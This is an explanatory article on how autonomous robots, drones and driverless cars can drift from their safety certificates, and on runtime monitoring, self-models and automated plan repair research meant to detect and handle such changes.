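# Runtime monitoring and recertification of autonomous systems whose capabilities change

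## Why can a certified autonomous system stop matching its certificate?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery drone or a robot that inspects oil rigs, that makes and carries out decisions without direct human intervention. Before such a machine works where it could hurt someone, an independent body often has to certify that it meets the applicable rules and may enter service. The certification applies to the machine as it was when assessed, doing stated things under stated conditions. Those conditions, abilities and behaviours are its certified bounds. The machine may no longer match its certificate after joints wear, the maker updates the software, new data changes the components that were trained on data, or roads close or flood. Runtime monitoring checks, while the machine works, whether it still behaves as its assessors expected. Recertification is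 a new certification of all or part of the machine after a change.

Certification involves both verification, which establishes whether a system meets its requirements, and validation, which establishes whether it does what people want in use. A pavement robot that meets a written requirement to stop half a metre from any obstacle could pass verification but fail validation because it keeps stopping across wheelchair ramps. Verification can be a mathematical proof. In model checking, a common technique, a program examines every possible execution of a model of the system. But Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that no finite model captures the real world accurately, so the proof applies to a simplification that is probably wrong somewhere.

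Certification is more a legal judgement than a scientific one, and it means that a system is "safe enough" rather than safe. In civil aviation, the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If no such failure is to occur in the life of the fleet, each of the hundred conditions can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers cannot measure software failure rates accurately below about 10⁻³, so most of the confidence in a certificate for critical software has to come from reasoning about the system, and that reasoning depends on premises.

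### Following a standard and arguing a case

Applicants can supply that reasoning in two ways. The older way is to follow a standard, a document in which experts specify how to develop the system and what evidence to submit. The usual example is DO-178B, long the guideline for airborne software. For the most critical software, it requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions independently affects the outcome. Rushby (2008) observes in *Runtime Certification* that the standard does not make clear whether these tests are meant as evidence of thorough testing, of well-written requirements or of the absence of unintended functions.

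The alternative is a safety case (also called an assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The applicant writes down the claims, the evidence and the argument linking them, and an assessor judges the whole. The practice began in Britain after inquiries into disasters in the petrochemical industry. Standards work well in fields that change slowly, because long experience supports the methods they prescribe, but they suit novel machines less well. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reviewed standards from robotics, medicine, cars and other fields and concluded that most cover autonomy little, if at all.

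For a machine that will change, the written argument has a further advantage, since its author can state the assumptions on which it rests. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, puts the core of such a case into one line of logic:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement it has to satisfy, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", so the line means that it follows from the assumptions that S meets R. Doubts that an assessor might otherwise express with "probably" or "presumably" become assumptions that engineers can examine one at a time.

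A Boeing 777 flight near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005 shows how this can go wrong. One of the aircraft's units measured its motion with several accelerometers and fed the autopilot. The designers had built the unit's restart procedure on the assumption, A₁, that at most one accelerometer would be faulty. The requirement, R, was that the unit give usable readings after a restart. The unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs with a series of wild excursions. The incident would not invalidate a proof that A₁ and S imply R, but the proof would not apply to that flight because A₁ was false.

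A false assumption removes the reason for believing that R holds, but it does not guarantee an accident, because the current task may not depend on that assumption. Rushby's 2008 slides for *Runtime Certification* list three grounds for trusting an assumption: a supporting argument, successful tests, or a check while the system runs. Only the runtime check is evidence about whether the assumption holds now, because arguments and tests completed before deployment are evidence about the past.

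### What can change

A change can affect any of the formula's three terms. The world can stop satisfying the assumptions A, the machine can stop matching the S that the assessors examined, or its owner can start wanting something other than R. Some changes affect more than one term. For example, a worn part alters S and also falsifies any assumption that the part is in good condition.

Wear and damage are the most familiar causes. When an inspection robot's joints loosen, its arm no longer reaches the position and angle it once did, and the quality of its inspections falls. Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe a sensor that should deliver 20 readings a second but drops to 10, a fault that can be found by counting the readings. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to catch because it still delivers 20 readings a second, but with the wrong values.

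An autonomous system can stop matching its certificate when its environment changes, even if its software stays the same. Rushby calls this "software aging". Weather can cause the same mismatch within hours. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. This kind of recall is a formal remedy for a safety defect and does not withdraw a certificate, but it involved a problem that also concerns certifiers, a road condition that the vehicle's responses did not adequately cover.

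A software update replaces part of S on purpose, often across a whole fleet within days. Makers send out many updates to repair faults, but such an update may not bring a machine back within its bounds. In November 2026 the US regulator opened an inquiry into whether a Waymo update from late 2025 had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

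Continued learning also changes S, without anyone issuing a new version. The learning may be limited, as when a flight controller tunes a few parameters within a fixed model to suit one particular aircraft. At the other extreme, a neural network learns with no fixed model, perhaps to keep a badly damaged aircraft flying. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, warned against treating such a network as just another way to write software and applying DO-178B to it. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), on the certification of AI systems with physical bodies, notes that a system that learns in service may expand its capabilities or develop unforeseen behaviour.

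A system can also stop matching its certificate when it is given a new task or does the same task in a new place. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, describe a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. The hazard is that it lands on a delivery robot below. A forced landing is unlikely in a suburb, where the signal is strong. In a city, dense concrete and steel buildings weaken the signal, which makes a lost connection, and therefore the hazard, more likely. If an operator moves the drone from the suburb to the city, the suburban safety argument no longer applies, even though the drone's hardware and software are unchanged.

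### Gaining an ability

An autonomous system can leave its certified bounds by gaining a capability as well as by developing a fault. Assessors examine the hazards of what the system can do, and a new ability brings hazards that could not arise before. According to Fisher, Collins and colleagues, current certification often assumes that a system faces a finite set of hazards, that people can identify them beforehand and that the set will not change over the system's life. A system that acquires abilities violates the last assumption even when all its old functions work perfectly.

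Waymo's freeway driving is a good example, although the federal filing concerns a defect, not a lapsed approval. In April and May 2026, its vehicles repeatedly entered freeway construction zones. In one set of events on 18 May, seven drove between the cones marking off closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), these vehicles could drive on freeways without a human driver, while the vehicles left out could not and did not need the remedy.

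### How fast, and who knows

The way to detect a change depends on how quickly it happens. When an antenna snaps or a road floods, a monitor can look for the abrupt change. But a robot arm that loses a little accuracy each week barely differs from one week to the next, so a monitor that compares it only with its recent behaviour will pass it every time. The monitor has to compare the arm with the condition that the assessors approved, and someone must have decided in advance how much deviation is too much.

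Whether anybody knows that a change is coming matters just as much. When an operator plans a change, it can be assessed before it is made. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers a pattern for this part of the safety argument, in which qualified people review each proposed change for its impact and risk, with enough detail to make an informed decision. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* is part of such a process. After California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area for the company's cars on 21 November 2025, Waymo used the letter to ask the state's utilities regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan to go with the expansion.

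A sensor can drift out of calibration without anyone noticing. Such changes are the main reason for runtime monitoring, but planned changes can need it too, because a documented update may have undocumented side effects.

### Recall everything, or let some continue?

After a change is discovered, the operator and the regulator have to decide what to do with machines already in use. Withdrawing and recertifying every affected machine is cautious, but very wasteful if the change has no effect on safety. Letting the machines continue is sensible if they still meet the requirement and dangerous if they do not. The right response may differ from one machine to the next. A faulty update reaches the whole fleet, so a fleet-wide response makes sense. If only one robot has a worn joint, and somebody can identify that robot, recalling a thousand others would achieve little.

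A middle option is to narrow what the machine may do. On the day of the flooding incident, Waymo excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads while it worked on a permanent fix. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose building certification around this option. Under their "dynamic certification", a certificate is a set of permitted pairs, each made up of a use and a context. Regulators add or remove pairs as evidence comes in, so the drone could lose its permission for the city but keep its permission for the suburb. The US drug regulator works in a similar way when it first approves a medicine for limited uses and widens the approval later.

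Restricting a system's operation works only if people know which conditions the problem affects, and lifting a restriction requires evidence that the cause is gone. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the events of May, began installing corrected software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The June fix evidently did not solve the problem, because California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions.

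### Moving part of certification to runtime

The idea that a machine might help with this decision developed from work on aircraft software in 2007 and 2008. In July 2007, Rushby argued that certification relies on the assumptions that the system is fixed and that its designers can anticipate every circumstance it will meet. Engineering practice was moving away from both assumptions. Configuration files of up to 50,000 lines already determined the final form of aircraft computers, and some systems could reconfigure themselves in operation. Testing every possible configuration in advance was very difficult, but it was much easier for a program to check only the configuration about to be installed. Rushby called this approach "just-in-time certification".

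Rushby extended the argument from configuration to behaviour. An analyst at the design stage has to consider every state a system could reach, whereas a program at runtime can start from the present state and check only a short way ahead. He asked why certifiers who trust automated analysis before deployment should not trust the same methods to monitor the system afterwards. The National Science Foundation (2007) funded the work at SRI with a $250,000 grant that began that August. A related three-year project on resilient aircraft control followed in January 2008. At a workshop in Budapest that spring, Rushby presented the assumptions formula under the title "runtime certification", a name he admitted was provocative.

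Under Rushby's proposal, only automated calculations could move to runtime, not human judgements, and he did not want monitoring to replace assessment before deployment. Monitoring also could not check every assumption. Rushby conceded that direct monitoring would not have been feasible on the Boeing 777, because faulty components cannot always be detected.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues applied the idea to autonomous robots and vehicles in 2018. In what they call self-certification, a machine checks whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate and takes remedial action if it is in danger of leaving them. They do not expect it to issue itself a new certificate. Even this limited task requires an up-to-date description of how the machine works and a precise statement of its bounds, both in a form its software can use.

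## What must a system know about itself to check its own certificate?

Fisher and colleagues' 2018 design includes the two descriptions that self-certification requires. The self-model describes the machine as it is now, and the safety model describes what the assessors approved. The design also has a task model, which describes the machine's work, and an interaction model, which describes its dealings with people. A decision-making program called an agent consults all four models. When Fisher and colleagues published the design, they had not yet built or tested it.

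"Self-certification" normally means a manufacturer certifying that its own product follows the rules. Here the machine does part of that job for the manufacturer, but it does not recertify itself. If an inspection robot gains a new arm, self-certification can at most show that the old certificate does not cover the arm. Fisher and colleagues also set aside the question of how to bring a machine back within its bounds after a failure.

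### The agent and its four models

The self-model lists the machine's parts, how they fit together and how well they work. An inspection robot's parts would include its arms, sensors, motors, power supply and planning software. Each entry describes how the part should behave, ideally in formal logic so that the machine can reason with it. While the robot works, health-monitoring software updates a part's entry when the part breaks. Prognostic methods, which estimate how much useful life a part has left, update the entry as the part wears.

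The safety model comes from the certification process and restates the safety case's assumptions, expected conditions and precautions against hazards in a form the agent can query. The task model holds the goals, jobs and schedule, such as which pipes on an oil rig the robot must inspect. The interaction model covers how the machine communicates with operators and inspectors and what it must tell them. It may be a simple menu of exchanges or a detailed model of what a person understands and expects. To plan an inspection, the agent takes the work from the task model, the robot's present abilities from the self-model and the limits from the safety model.

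Fisher and colleagues expect continuous updates to the models but do not say who may update which model. Health-monitoring software can mark a joint as worn, because that only makes the self-model more accurate. If the same software could raise the speed limit in the safety model, the machine would in effect be rewriting its own certificate, so only the people responsible for certification should change that model. An operator can reasonably change the task model, as long as the agent checks each new task against the safety model.

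This design differs from an ordinary feedback controller mainly in having an agent. A controller adjusts the machine in response to sensor readings, whereas an agent with a self-model can decide that a sensor is faulty and stop using it. Fisher and colleagues also want the agent to be able to explain its choices. *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2020) bases machine self-awareness on this kind of agent, which represents its key decisions and intentions as explicit symbols that people can inspect and verification software can analyse.

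### A broken antenna and a false alarm

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the design with an unmanned aircraft that must report its flight status to a ground station at least once a second. The interaction model contains this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□♦≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The square means "always", and the diamond with "≤1" means "within one second". The self-model contains a rule about the antenna:

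working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

The antenna works if and only if the aircraft can send information to the user and receive information from the user.

In the example, the health-monitoring software detects damage to the antenna that transmits the reports and updates the self-model. The agent now holds the belief (a stored statement that it treats as true) that the antenna is not working. A runtime monitor attached to the safety model infers that the aircraft cannot send reports. The aircraft can therefore no longer meet the status requirement, so the monitor alerts the agent to a safety-critical communication failure. The monitor does not have to wait for one second to pass without a report.

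If only reception has failed, the aircraft can continue to send its status and still meet the requirement. If transmission has failed, the agent can search the self-model for another way to communicate, which may mean reconfiguring the software. If it finds none, the aircraft can make an emergency landing. In each case, the agent uses the interaction model to decide how to involve people.

But the monitor's inference is invalid. Under the rule, "not working" means only that the aircraft cannot send or cannot receive:

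| Can it send? | Can it receive? | Is the antenna "working" under the rule? | Can it report its status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

An aircraft that can send but not receive would set off the alarm while still reporting every second. The false alarm could be dangerous if it led to an emergency landing, since people or other machines may be below. Fisher and colleagues allow for the agent to discover that only reception has failed, but it cannot learn this from the rule. It needs the more specific information that the health-monitoring software originally had, which was that the damage affected transmission. The self-model lost that information by recording only that the antenna was not working.

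The same rule could also cause a missed alarm. A different monitor might raise an alarm only when the requirement contradicts the self-model. It would find no contradiction here, because the rule leaves open the possibility that only reception has failed, so it would let an aircraft that cannot transmit keep flying. We can conclude from the rule only that the aircraft's ability to transmit is unknown. The agent could then transmit a test message. A reply would show that both directions work, but silence would not show which had failed.

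Separate entries for sending and receiving would solve this problem, but the rule would still have a deeper flaw because it equates a component's condition with a capability. If the aircraft switches to a spare radio and can send and receive again, the rule implies that the broken antenna is working. If tall buildings block the signal, the rule implies that an intact antenna is broken. A better self-model would record each antenna's condition separately from the aircraft's ability to communicate, and would state that communication requires at least one working radio and a usable signal.

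### Right timing, wrong data

To detect that the sensor's rate has fallen from 20 readings a second to 10, the agent needs only the expected rate in its self-model. It can then tell the operator, change the mission, ignore the sensor or rely on other sensors. The robot may still be within its certified bounds, depending on its speed and how far the safety case allows it to travel between readings. At 2 metres a second, it normally travels 10 centimetres between readings, and with the fault it travels 20. That is within bounds if the safety case allows for 25 centimetres, but if it allows for only 15, the robot must slow to 1.5 metres a second or stop.

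To detect a sensor that has lost its calibration, Fisher and colleagues suggest that the self-model should also describe the form of data to expect, but many errors leave that form unchanged. If a distance sensor begins to read 20 centimetres too long, a reading of 3.2 metres looks as plausible as the true 3.0. Comparison with a second sensor may reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, and it reveals nothing if both have the same error. The robot could test the sensor against a wall at a known distance from its charging dock, but only while docked.

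### From the safety case to the monitor

The safety model and its monitors also depend on how well someone has translated the certification documents. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are large, informal documents and extracting monitors from them automatically was likely to be extremely complex. They were unsure whether safety cases would contain enough detail, or would always give it in the same place. The monitors must cover all the key safety constraints without using too much of the machine's computing power.

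Translating a safety requirement into a formula can involve decisions about safety. A safety case might say that the operator must "remain aware" of an aircraft's status, and an engineer might translate this as one message a second. If one message every ten seconds would be enough, the monitor will raise needless alarms. If the operator needs two a second, the monitor will miss real violations. Engineers can prove that the monitor checks the formula correctly, but this does not show that they chose the right formula.

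An inspector could test some of the translated rules by questioning the agent. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. An inspector asks why it cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The agent tries out the instruction without moving the rover and finds that the plan would violate the minimum distance. A second program, the explainer, turns this result into an answer. This requires the agent and the explainer to receive all the rover's information. Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the design. Such a dry run tests whether the agent obeys its rules, but it cannot reveal that a drum is missing from the rover's map.

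### Self-models for offshore robots

Several of the researchers behind the 2018 proposal worked on robots for offshore energy sites, and two of them helped build a working self-model for such a robot. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which uses an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of thing in a system and how they relate. Adding the robot's own parts to the ontology produces a knowledge graph, a network in which software can follow the links from one part to another.

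Each critical part has a set of possible states, such as "on", "ready" or "high temperature", and a list of events that move it from one state to another. Links between parts express causes and other relations, with words such as "must", "should" and "might" to indicate how certain they are. The software uses these links to reason about parts that have no sensor. For example, it can infer a possible problem with a wheel from the states of connected parts.

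Mitchell and colleagues tested the model on a two-armed wheeled robot at a training site laid out like an offshore substation. The robot made two inspection scans, and on its way back extra code simulated three problems. When the motor temperature rose and when the computer ran short of processing capacity, the robot warned the operator and continued. When the battery charge fell below the fault threshold, it stopped and waited for recovery. The test shows that a real robot can use a self-model to make such decisions, but not how well the model detects real faults, because the researchers chose the problems and simulated them in software. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator could set the thresholds, which people choose, wrongly.

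They describe the robot as self-certifying its "state of health", which is narrower than what Fisher and colleagues had in mind. Checking the certificate requires a safety model as well as a health check. A healthy robot can be outside its certified bounds, like the delivery drone moved from the suburb to the city, and wear doesn't necessarily put a robot outside them if the safety case allowed for it.

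One of the team, Osama Zaki, later wrote that the ontology had gaps because some of the knowledge needed for safety was not readily available, such as the condition of the battery. Zaki (2024), in *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, tried to fill such gaps with data. A small wheeled robot drove around a 1.6-metre square, first normally and then with one of five faults:

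- an interruption to its laser scanner
- an interruption to its motion sensor
- a drifting estimate of its position
- a deflated tyre
- a heavy bag in its path that the scanner could not see

Zaki trained a neural network to tell normal from abnormal runs, and an expert helped turn the results into new rules for the ontology. Training took about two hours, too long to repeat during a mission. The paper does not report how often the rules detected the faults.

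Speed may also limit what these models can monitor. Mitchell and colleagues report a reasoning time of about 15 milliseconds for an ontology of around 3 megabytes. Zaki reports about 2 seconds for one of 0.34 megabytes and 30 seconds for one of 4 megabytes, without explaining the difference. At Zaki's speeds, an ontology could help diagnose a worn motor but would be too slow to enforce a requirement to report every second, which would need a small dedicated monitor.

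### Finding out why a task is impossible

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the obstacle. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (Swanbeck and Pryor, 2026) presents a model that engineers use to design a robot and that the robot continues to use in service. The model specifies what each piece of hardware, software and behaviour needs and provides. A solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, then determines whether the robot's present configuration can do its task.

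If no configuration can do the task, the solver looks for a set of constraints M with two properties: M has no solution, but removing any single constraint from M gives it one. Every constraint in M is therefore part of the explanation. The solver can also calculate the smallest change that would make the task possible. It replaces a requirement that a quantity q be at least r with

q + δ ≥ r

and finds the smallest shortfall δ that gives a solution. If several requirements could give way, it minimises a weighted sum of their shortfalls. In one test, Swanbeck and Pryor set a budget of $500 for a search-and-rescue robot that needed a $20,000 laser scanner. In 0.08 seconds the solver identified the scanner's cost as the obstacle, out of 94 constraints. It took 11.4 seconds to calculate that the budget had to rise by $19,860.

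In a trial, a four-legged robot entered a room too dark for its colour camera to detect people. The solver found a new configuration that used a thermal camera. A human teammate swapped the cameras, the robot changed its own software, and it then found a person in the dark. On the robot's own computer, the solver took about 5 to 7 seconds to find a new configuration for problems like this one.

Swanbeck and Pryor were not writing about certification, and a certified robot could use their method only with restrictions. The thermal camera made the task possible again, but assessors who had examined the robot only with its colour camera would have no evidence about the new configuration, so the robot could leave its certified bounds by repairing itself. Calculating the smallest change carries a similar risk, because that change could be a smaller safety distance rather than a harmless increase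 in a budget. Engineers can specify which requirements the solver may weaken, and for a certified robot they would have to exclude the safety limits. The robot seeks human approval before weakening a requirement, but that approval would not be enough if the person giving it had no authority to change the certificate.

### What the designers left out

One objection to all these designs is that a self-model covers only what its designers thought to include, and the experiments largely support this. Zaki's rules came from five faults that the researchers had chosen. Swanbeck and Pryor's robot recognised the dark room because somebody had written a check on the camera image's brightness. Swanbeck and Pryor say that the reasoning depends on the precision of the model. Their model treated colour and thermal images as equivalent for finding people, but the two would not be interchangeable for objects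 close to the temperature of their surroundings.

The objection is weaker when the model describes normal behaviour instead of listing faults. A monitor that checks for 20 readings a second will detect a lower rate whether the cause is a loose cable, an overloaded computer or a fault nobody has seen before, so its designers only have to anticipate the symptom. Swanbeck and Pryor's model can also accept some things its designers did not list, such as a new type of object that an operator asks the robot to find, but it cannot account for a kind of constraint that nobody has described.

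The safety model has a more serious gap, because it inherits any omissions in the safety case. If the assessors never considered flooding, the safety model will contain no limit on water depth, and a vehicle with a perfect self-model could drive into a flood without breaking any of its rules. One precaution is to list the conditions in which the machine may operate and treat all others as out of bounds. This protects against unforeseen conditions only if the machine can recognise when its surroundings don't match the list.

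Learning can reduce the designers' role, and some robots build models of their own bodies from data. A robot can also compare the result of each action with the intended result, which can reveal a problem even when every part passes its health check.

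## How does a robot notice that one of its actions no longer works?

A robot can notice that an action no longer works if it has a description of what the action should achieve and checks each result against it. A single failure may have a temporary cause, such as a person standing in the way, so the robot must also record how often the action fails. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues proposed adding these descriptions of actions to a robot's self-model. They later built a program that detects persistent failures, works out what the action does now and repairs the robot's plans (*Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, 2023).

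### Beliefs, goals and plans

The program is written in Gwendolen, a language for "belief-desire-intention" agents. Such an agent has beliefs, desires (its goals), and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now and the steps it has chosen). It repeatedly senses its surroundings, picks a plan that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries out the next step.

A programmer writes the plans in advance. For a robot that patrols four waypoints, numbered 0 to 3, one plan could be:

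+!at(1) : {at(0)} ← move(0,1), +!at(2)

The plan applies when the robot believes it is at waypoint 0 and has a new goal of being at waypoint 1. The robot then performs move(0,1), which should take it from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, and adopts the goal of being at waypoint 2. Ready-made plans save computing time, and engineers can verify them before deployment. But this plan works only as long as move(0,1) leads to waypoint 1. If debris blocks the path and the robot's obstacle avoidance steers it to waypoint 3, the plan fails.

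An action description makes this dependence explicit. It has the form {before} action {after}:

{at(0)} move(0,1) {−at(0), +at(1)}

The first part, the precondition, means that the robot must be at waypoint 0. The last part, the postcondition, means that it should stop believing that it is at 0 and start believing that it is at 1.

Many agent languages that use such descriptions assume the postcondition holds. When the action ends, the agent adds at(1) to its beliefs without checking, so it could continue its patrol from a place it never reached. Stringer and colleagues' agent compares the postcondition with what it perceives. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* describes a 2026 system that makes this comparison by turning each condition into a question about a camera image. Before picking up a cup, the system checks that the cup is on the table and within reach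 and that the gripper is empty. Afterwards it checks that the robot is holding the cup. If not, it corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan.

If somebody has moved the cup, the robot only needs a new plan. But if the path from 0 to 1 now always leads to 3, replanning is not enough, because the new plan may rely on the same false description of the path. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that feedback may then have to change the model behind the plan as well as the plan.

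### When is an action finished?

Real actions take time, so the agent also needs to know when to judge the result. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (University of Manchester, 2025), Stringer gives each action an expected duration and separate conditions for success, failure and aborting. In one example, a robot has five minutes to drive along a hallway to a fire exit and photograph it. The action succeeds if the robot reaches the exit. Crowds sometimes push it towards the entrance at the other end, which counts as a failure, and the robot tries again. If it has reached neither after five minutes, it aborts the action. The agent can react to other events while the robot is driving.

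Engineers have to write these conditions carefully. Stringer's formula for failure is "not at the fire exit", which is already true when the robot sets off. The example works only because Stringer treats arrival at the entrance as the failure. The agent also records aborted attempts, but Stringer's pseudocode counts only failures, so a hallway that had become permanently too slow to cross would never trigger a repair.

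### From a log to a new description

After each attempt, the agent adds an entry to a log with the action, the change in its beliefs and the outcome. The log has a fixed length, and once it is full each new entry replaces the oldest. Occasional failures over a long period therefore do not add up. Each action also has its own failure threshold, n, because some actions naturally fail more often than others:

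{before} action {after} [n]

When the log contains n failures of an action, the agent marks the action as deprecated and stops relying on its description. (Stringer and colleagues' definition requires more than n failures, but their worked example deprecates the action after the nth.) The agent then uses the logged failures to write a new description.

Suppose that the threshold for move(0,1) is four. At first, the robot gets around an obstacle but ends up at waypoint 3. Later, more debris piles up and it has to return to waypoint 0. The agent gives the oldest failure a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on:

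| Attempt | Change in beliefs | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | −at(0), +at(1) | Success | none |
| 2 | −at(0), +at(3) | Failure | 1 |
| 3 | −at(0), +at(3) | Failure | 2 |
| 4 | No change | Failure | 3 |
| 5 (newest) | No change | Failure | 4 |

The agent adds up the weights for each result. Ending at waypoint 3 scores 1 + 2 = 3, and "no change" scores 3 + 4 = 7. The agent chooses "no change", so the new description has an empty postcondition:

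{at(0)} move(0,1) {}

The weights allow a recent result to outweigh older ones before it is in the majority. Out of ten failures, the newest four outweigh the other six by 34 to 21, but the newest three fall short of the other seven by 27 to 28. The calculation ignores successes, however. If an action with a threshold of four had sixteen successes and four failures in its log, its new description would be based entirely on the failures, even though the action had worked 80% of the time.

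The agent also treats each set of belief changes as a single result. If the robot ends up at waypoint 3 twice but sees a second robot only one of those times, the agent counts two different results and splits the weight between them. Stringer and colleagues suggest weighting each belief separately.

### Repairing the plans

Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019) presented the repair method in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* and assumed that another component had already detected the fault. Their agent removes the faulty action from its list and calls a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. In their example, a Mars rover can no longer drive from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2. The planner finds a detour through waypoint 3, and the agent inserts it into all three of the rover's missions. One mission had just brought the rover from 3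 to 1, so the repaired version sends it straight back to 3. Cardoso and colleagues accepted such inefficient routes so that they could use a fast planner.

Stringer and colleagues keep the failed action, with its new description, because it may still be useful. If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, the planner could have replaced move(0,1) with:

move(0,1), move(3,1)

If move(0,1) has no effect, the planner needs a different route, such as move(0,3) followed by move(3,1). The first action takes the robot to 3 and the second takes it to 1. If there is no other route, the planner cannot repair the plan.

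Stringer and colleagues tested the repair on a patrol of five waypoints, with move(0,1) leading to waypoint 2 instead of 1. The robot always had the four moves in its original plan, and they varied the probability that it had each of the other possible moves. They made ten runs at each setting. The program repaired the plan in three runs when the probability was 10%, and in nine or ten when it was 50% or higher. With few extra moves, the repairs could be long. In one run the robot had to travel 0–2–3–1–2–3–4, six moves instead of the original four.

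A repair can also disrupt a later step, because the planner considers only the conditions before and after the failed action. For example, a detour through a puddle might get the robot to the right waypoint but leave its wheels wet when its next action requires dry ones. Stringer and colleagues propose giving the planner information about the rest of the plan. Even a repair that works produces a plan that nobody verified before deployment.

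### Missed faults and false alarms

The length of the log and the threshold together determine how quickly the agent reacts. To see how they interact, suppose that an action has a threshold of four, that its attempts are independent, and that the log keeps a fixed number of them. The table gives the probability that the log contains at least four failures at a given moment:

| Attempts kept | Action that fails 1 time in 10 | Action that fails 1 time in 2 |
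|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 20 | 13% | 99.9% |

If an action normally fails one time in ten and a fault makes it fail one time in two, an agent that keeps a log of five attempts will often miss the fault, and one that keeps a log of twenty will often raise a false alarm. Ten is a reasonable compromise, but the agent checks again after every failure, so it will still raise false alarms on a long mission.

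In Stringer's program, all the actions share one log, which makes the choice harder. If a robot performs ten different actions on each patrol and the log holds twenty entries, each action appears only about twice. An action that fails once on every patrol would never reach a threshold of three failures. Stringer suggests giving each action its own log, with a length based on its threshold.

Stringer and colleagues consider a badly chosen threshold a minor problem, because the robot would soon collect enough new failures to correct a wrong description. That is true if the robot keeps using the action. But if it has learned that move(0,1) has no effect, a planner looking for the shortest route has no reason to include that action. The robot also doesn't try out actions just to see what happens, since that could be dangerous. It could therefore keep avoiding a path that was blocked for one afternoon,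 even after somebody had cleared it.

The threshold also determines how many times the robot repeats a failing action before it adapts. Stringer gives the example of a drone whose faulty rotors make it lose an extra 10 metres of height on each manoeuvre. With a threshold of four, the drone would lose an extra 40 metres before the agent changed the description. In such cases, Stringer recommends a controlled stop instead of an attempt to learn.

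### Results in simulation

Stringer's thesis tests the complete method in three simulated environments. Two are maps, with four and nine waypoints, where the robot has to visit a series of waypoints and return. The third is a hallway with four rooms, where the robot has to leave its room, photograph an emergency exit and return. In each run, a script secretly altered a set share of the movement actions so that they no longer worked as intended. An altered action failed in the same way throughout the run. Stringer did 50 runs at each failure level, for a total of 1,950.

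| Share of actions altered | 4-point map | 9-point map | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% completed | 100% completed | 100% completed |
| Half | 100% | 82% | 32% |
| All | 99% | 58% | 8% |

The figures are approximate. Fifty runs that each succeed or fail cannot average exactly 99%, so some averages may include partly completed routes. The 58% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

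The differences come mainly from connectivity, the number of waypoints the robot can reach directly from each waypoint. On the four-point map, every waypoint has a direct route to all three others, so the robot can usually reach the same place another way. On the nine-point map, a waypoint has direct routes to an average of 4.4 of the other eight. The average journey on that map takes 1.47 actions instead of one, which gives the robot more chances to meet a failure.

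In the hallway, only one action leads to the spot where the robot must take the photograph. When Stringer altered one of the 14 movement actions, there was a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, that it was this one. The completion rate fell by 6 percentage points, almost exactly as expected if losing that action usually made the mission fail. The robot still completed a few missions when every action was altered, probably because another altered action happened to take it to the right spot. The planner can use an altered action like any other once the agent has learned where it leads.

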